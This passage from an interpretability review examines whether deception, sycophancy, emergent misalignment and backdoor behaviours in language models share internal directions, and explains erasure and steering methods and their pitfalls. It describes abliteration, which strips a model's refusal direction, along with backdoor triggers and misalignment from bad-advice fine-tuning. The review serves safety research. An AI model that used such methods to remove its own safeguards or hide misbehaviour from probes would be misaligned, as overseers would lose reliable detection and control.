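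| Bakman and colleagues | narrow harm from acceptable data | aligned from misaligned replies on each model's own subject | nearly unrelated directions |
| Nadaf | general misalignment from bad advice | original from fine-tuned model | similar shifts |
| Hunter and colleagues | 24 good and bad traits | original from fine-tuned model, on neutral prompts | shared drift, few recognisable clusters |

Models that start from the same weights and are fine-tuned on conversational bad advice seem to share a misalignment direction, at least in the Qwen and Olmo models. The best evidence is that removing the medical model's direction from the sports model eliminated most of the sports model's misalignment. Drift cannot easily explain this, because the extraction method cancels it out, and any medical content left in the direction should have little to do with reckless sports advice. The medical model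 in Hunter's Llama comparison is an exception, so the result may not hold for every model family.

It is still unclear whether insecure code shares a misalignment direction with the advice datasets. Steering with OpenAI's persona feature could almost completely suppress the misalignment from insecure code and also reduced it from other bad data, which suggests a common part. Li and colleagues' cosines and removal experiment suggest otherwise. But OpenAI steered GPT-4o with a feature found by examining many fine-tuned models, while Li and colleagues took a direction from one Olmo model and applied it to another. A common feature could exist in both cases without being the largest part of the difference between misaligned and aligned replies.

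None of these results shows whether deception, sycophancy and sabotage share a direction. Medicine, finance and sport are subjects rather than behaviour families, and a direction shared across them could produce different behaviour in different models. Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can have very different profiles across the eight behaviours in EMERGE.

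A more informative comparison would use models trained separately to deceive, to flatter and to sabotage. Each would have a control model fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts, and researchers would subtract the control's activations instead of the original model's. If the misaligned model shifts by (4, 3, 0, 2) and its control by (4, 3, 0, 0), subtracting leaves (0, 0, 0, 2) and removes the shifts caused by fine-tuning in general and by the topic of the prompts. Any remaining similarity between the three behaviours would be much harder to attribute to fine-tuning itself.

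## Removing and steering directions to test what the model uses

In the best experiments on emergent misalignment, removing a direction found in one model from a second model made the second model behave better, so the direction must have affected its answers. A probe's AUROC shows only that two kinds of text produce different activations, a difference that later layers may not use.

People make "abliterated" versions of open-weight models, which no longer refuse harmful requests, by removing from the weights a direction that the model needs in order to refuse. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared abliterated and ordinary versions of four small models. Probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones equally well in both versions, to within 0.003 AUROC. The activations of an abliterated model still contain the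 information that a request is harmful, but that information no longer leads to a refusal.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. They steered the models with a direction built from the same generic questions that Anthropic had used to detect its sleeper agents, but this worked no better than steering with random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspect model won't know the trigger.

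Researchers can erase a direction from stored activations and train a new probe on what remains to learn whether the same information is readable elsewhere. To learn whether the model uses that information, they have to erase the direction, or add more of it, while the model is running.

### How erasure works

In the earlier example of true and false statements, the topic shifts every activation by some amount t along (1, 1), so a true statement has activation (t + 1, t) and a false one has activation (t − 1, t).

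The simplest procedure is to train a probe, project its direction out of the activations and train a new probe on the result. Logistic regression finds a direction of roughly (1, −1) here. Projecting out that direction puts true statements at (t + ½, t + ½) and false ones at (t − ½, t − ½), so a new probe along (1, 1) can still partly separate them.

Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, repeats this cycle until a new probe does no better than chance, or for a fixed number of rounds. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones. In the example, the second round removes (1, 1) and every activation ends up at (0, 0), which erases the information about topic as well as truth.

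LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) avoids most of that damage. It relies on the fact that a linear classifier trained with a standard loss has nothing to learn if both classes have the same average. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For two classes, it replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − δ · [δᵀS⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀS⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference of means, μ the overall average and S the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction estimates how far x leans towards one class, allowing for how the entries vary together, and the formula subtracts that much of δ. In the example, this amounts to subtracting the second entry from the first to find the truth signal, then taking that signal out of the first entry.

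| Procedure | True statement | False statement | Can a linear probe still tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (t + 1, t) | (t − 1, t) | yes |
| Project out the logistic-regression direction | (t + ½, t + ½) | (t − ½, t − ½) | partly |
| Two rounds of INLP | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| Project out the difference of means | (0, t) | (0, t) | no |
| LEACE | (t, t) | (t, t) | no |

LEACE leaves the topic unchanged. None of these procedures guarantees that a non-linear probe will fail, or that erasure will hold on data that differs from the fitting data.

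### Shared and specific truth directions

To find directions specific to one domain, Ying and colleagues ran INLP in two stages on their truth and lying datasets. They first trained probes on all the domains together and removed the directions those probes found. Then they ran INLP again on each domain separately.

In the full version, they also removed directions shared by only some domains. They removed five directions shared by all domains, three more shared by definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth, and six more shared by definitional, empirical and fictional truth. Finally, they extracted four directions for each domain alone.

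The first general direction's accuracy across all domains ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. Each domain-specific direction was accurate on its own domain and close to chance on the others.

The general directions are harder to interpret because the procedure can produce one from domains that share nothing. For the unrelated kinds of misbehaviour at (3, 0) and (0, 3), that direction was (1, 1). Projecting it out moves the two kinds to (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5), so a probe for one now ranks the other backwards. With ten such kinds instead of two, the reversal would be much weaker and each probe would perform close to chance on the other kinds, which is roughly what Ying and colleagues found.

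They raise this possibility themselves, suggesting that a universal direction might be a sum of domain-specific ones. The five types of truth probably still share a real component, because a probe trained on one type transferred well to the rest. There is no such evidence that sycophantic lies share it. A useful check would be to find the general directions without using sycophantic lies, then test them on those lies.

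The number of directions INLP finds doesn't show how many separate representations the model has. If an activation holds the same signal in five entries, INLP may find five directions for it, or only one if the first probe weights all five equally.

To look for directions shared by some domains but not all, Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one type of truth at a time and retrained their probes. Performance on the erased type fell to chance, as the method is designed to ensure. Probes for the other types remained perfect on their own data, so none of those types depended entirely on what LEACE had removed. But the probes now transferred to some domains and failed on others, and where they failed depended on which type had been erased. The researchers fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, and it assigned the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains.

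This kind of cross-erasure can provide good evidence that two families are not identical, because if they were, erasing one would erase the other. However, two datasets of the same behaviour never have exactly the same difference of means, so erasing one will usually leave some readable signal in the other. As a control, a researcher should compare the signal that survives erasure across families with the signal that survives across datasets within one family.

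### Two studies of harmful content

Erase-and-refit tests on harmful requests have given apparently opposite results. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B for 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate, with an average test accuracy of 0.90. When the researchers removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe for the same kind of harm, accuracy was again high across kinds and layers.

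Each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts and ten ordinary ones. Every prompt supplied many tokens, but tokens from the same prompt have a lot in common, so a second probe can easily separate the harmful prompts from the ordinary ones in another way. A detector that combined all 55 probes averaged only 0.65 accuracy on two other datasets.

The 55 original directions were also nearly the same. At every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their total variance, measured from zero. Every probe contrasted its harmful prompts with ordinary instructions from one dataset, Alpaca, so the common direction may partly represent how those instructions differ from questions about harm. This weakens what otherwise looks like strong evidence that the kinds of harm share a representation. Removing the weapons direction and then refitting the probe for employment scams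 would have been more informative than removing each kind's own direction.

Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, removed the difference of means and refitted. Across four instruction-tuned models, the average AUROC fell from close to 1 to 0.598 for activations made by taking each entry's highest value across the prompt's tokens, and to 0.780 for activations from the last token of a prompt in the model's chat format. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the signal lies mostly along one direction for each way of extracting activations.

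Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies removed different directions. Shah and colleagues removed probe weights, which usually leaves the class averages different, as projecting out (1, −1) did for the true and false statements. Llorente-Saguer removed the difference of means, which makes the class averages equal on the prompts used to fit it. A new linear probe then has little left to learn from those prompts in any model, so a large drop is almost guaranteed, whether the signal was in one entry or spread over fifty.

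Some signal can still remain, because Llorente-Saguer's fitting method maximises a smoothed version of AUROC. For example, if three harmful prompts score 1, 1 and −2 and three harmless prompts all score 0, both groups average 0 but the AUROC is 0.67.

The two extraction methods gave directions about 73° apart (cosine 0.29), although both used the same chat-formatted prompts and both directions detected harm well. Removing the last-token direction changed the AUROC by at most 0.020 when Llorente-Saguer used the highest values across tokens. A study that pooled deceptive replies one way and sycophantic replies another could therefore find nearly unrelated directions even if the model represented the two behaviours identically.

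### Changing a running model

Shah and colleagues also intervened while Llama was answering 100 harmful prompts. Llama normally gave safe answers to 89% of them, and to 91% when they removed either the dominant harm direction or all 55 directions. The change was small partly because only 11 answers could have improved. Steering strongly enough along the dominant direction made all the answers safe, but somewhat reduced the model's accuracy on general questions. Steering also lowered the success rate of an automated jailbreaking method from 94% to 50%.

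Removal and steering gave such different results because removal takes away whatever activation the model normally has along a direction, while steering can push activations far outside their normal range. Later layers may then react to values they would never otherwise receive. A steering effect therefore shows that the direction can control the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the model ordinarily uses the direction to produce that behaviour.

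Ying and colleagues tested their truth directions by steering Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's. The domain-specific directions raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio itself by about 5%. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07, which reduces the ratio by about 7%.

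These effects were small, and they were largest when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. When it initially favoured the wrong answer, steering did almost nothing. Ying and colleagues conclude that steering works better with domain-specific directions than with general ones. That is true of this test, although the general direction had a slightly larger effect on the answers, which went the wrong way.

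The choice of test may explain the difference. All the questions were factual, and so were many of the datasets used to find the domain-specific directions, but the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The sycophancy direction lowered the score even more than the general one did. To show that truth domains have separate causal roles, researchers would need to steer with each domain's direction and measure the effect on every domain, including sycophancy.

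The same crossed design would work for misbehaviour. These are the main results a researcher could get by using a deception direction and measuring both deception and sycophancy:

| Intervention and result | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the direction reduces both | a component that both behaviours use | general damage to the model |
| Removing it reduces only deception | at least partly separate mechanisms | sycophancy can use another copy of the same signal |
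| Removing it reduces neither | neither behaviour depends on this direction alone | other copies support both behaviours |
| Adding the direction increases both | a shared component | the vector also contains something unrelated to deception |
| Adding it increases only deception | at least partly separate mechanisms | sycophancy responds at a different strength |

Repeating the test with a sycophancy direction would help, because an effect that appears with only one of the two directions is harder to attribute to a component that both behaviours use. Selective effects from steering with both directions would still not be conclusive. For example, steering with the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had selective effects, but a shared agreement signal could have produced them.

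### Side effects of steering

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, made the broadest study of how steering one behaviour changes others. They steered three models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias. They built the vectors with five methods and tested the models on 17 datasets, which also covered social behaviours, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They summarise side effects as

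entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²)

where y and y′ are the scores before and after steering, and the average covers every dataset outside the steered category. Squaring removes the sign, so a model that becomes 5 points more sycophantic and one that becomes 5 points less sycophantic look the same.

Social behaviours, which include sycophancy and attempts to prolong a conversation, changed a great deal whichever behaviour the researchers steered, as did moral and political judgement. Making models answer harmful requests usually made them more sycophantic. Harmfulness and sycophancy might share a component, or sycophancy might change easily whatever is steered, including bias or hallucination. To support a shared component, steering harmfulness would have to change sycophancy more than equally strong steering towards other targets does.

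General damage to the models could explain the side effects. Reasoning scores hardly changed, with entanglement below 2%, which seems to count against this explanation. But those scores came from multiple-choice questions, which Harabor and colleagues warn can miss the damage steering does to written answers. For the social behaviours, Siu and colleagues had a language model judge free-text replies, so part of the contrast with reasoning may come from the difference in format. The shifts in political views are harder to explain by format, because that test asks the model to choose between two opinions.

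The side effects also varied between models. Steering towards harmful answers severely worsened explicit bias and moral judgement in Llama-3.1-8B but had negligible effects on them in Qwen-2.5-7B. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B to the political left and Llama to the right. This could mean that the relationships between behaviours differ from model to model, as the relationship between sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions seemed to.

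Even within one model, the side effects depended on how the researchers built the vector. Siu and colleagues used two methods to build vectors that reduce hallucinations about facts missing from Llama's context. Both vectors worked, but one also reduced answers that contradicted the context, while the other increased them. Because the vectors had the same target, shared mechanisms between behaviours can't be the only explanation for their side effects. A side effect is therefore better evidence about a particular vector than about the behaviour the vector targets, unless the same side effect recurs across several methods.

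Results can also depend on how researchers measure the behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same steering to four models while the models answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risky tasks. The directions that controlled what the models said about their risk-taking were largely separate from those that controlled what they did. A study that measured deception by questionnaire and sabotage by action might therefore find separate directions only because it measured the two behaviours differently.

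### One vector with four effects

Most inferences from steering depend on a direction having a stable meaning, so that adding more of it intensifies one behaviour and adding two directions combines two behaviours. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both assumptions in ordinary language models. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, including negative sentiment, with only one task at each of four strengths.

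Adding the same direction at different strengths can trigger different responses because later layers are not linear. For example, one part of a layer might respond only when the first entry of its input is between 1 and 2, and another only when that entry is between 3 and 4. If the entry starts at 0, adding the vector (1, 0) at strength 1.5 would trigger the first response, and adding it at strength 3.5 would trigger the second.

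Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer a model towards a different task, but whose sum steers it towards an unrelated third task. So if adding a deception vector and a sycophancy vector together produced sabotage, that would be poor evidence that sabotage is a combination of deception and sycophancy.

One objection is that Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, while researchers compute differences of means from examples of a behaviour. Hewitt replies that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are not especially natural either, and that vectors trained by optimisation steer better. These vectors don't show that difference-of-means vectors behave the same way, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. But they do show that two behaviours responding to the same direction need not have anything in common. Testing several strengths is an easy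 precaution. If one vector increases deception at low strength and sycophancy only at high strength, the case for a shared component is weaker than if both rise together.

### Answers that bypass the truth directions

Removing a direction has a different weakness, because a direction can track an answer closely without influencing it much. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. The models then accepted 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth probes also scored those falsehoods as more true under the persona.

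When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the persona's effect on the model's answers fell by only 0% to 13%. This suggests that the persona did not change the answers mainly by changing what the model represented as true. A probe at the position where the model gives its answer had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with that answer, but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less certain of the mechanism.

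A shift in a probe's scores also needs a control before it counts as a change in what the model represents as true. *When role playing do models believe what they say* compares the probe's scores on falsehoods that a persona from the past would believe with its scores on falsehoods about the same topics that the persona would not. If the persona raised both sets of scores equally, the probe would not be tracking the persona's beliefs.

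Ghosh's result doesn't prove that the models ignored truth. Ying and colleagues found that models can have several truth directions at right angles to one another, so other copies of the signal may have survived the removal. A model may also represent truth along a different direction when it plays the scholar than when it acts as the ordinary assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models represent the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas, and that probes and steering vectors work better for some personas than others as a result. If the truth directions came from ordinary statements, removing them could miss the ones the model uses when it plays the scholar.

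This matters for deception and sycophancy because researchers often elicit them with personas. Suppose removing a deception direction has no effect on a sycophantic persona. Before concluding that the two behaviours are separate, a researcher should check that the direction affects deception under that persona. They should also extract a new deception direction under the persona and repeat the removal, in case the first removal failed only because the persona changed how the model represents deception.
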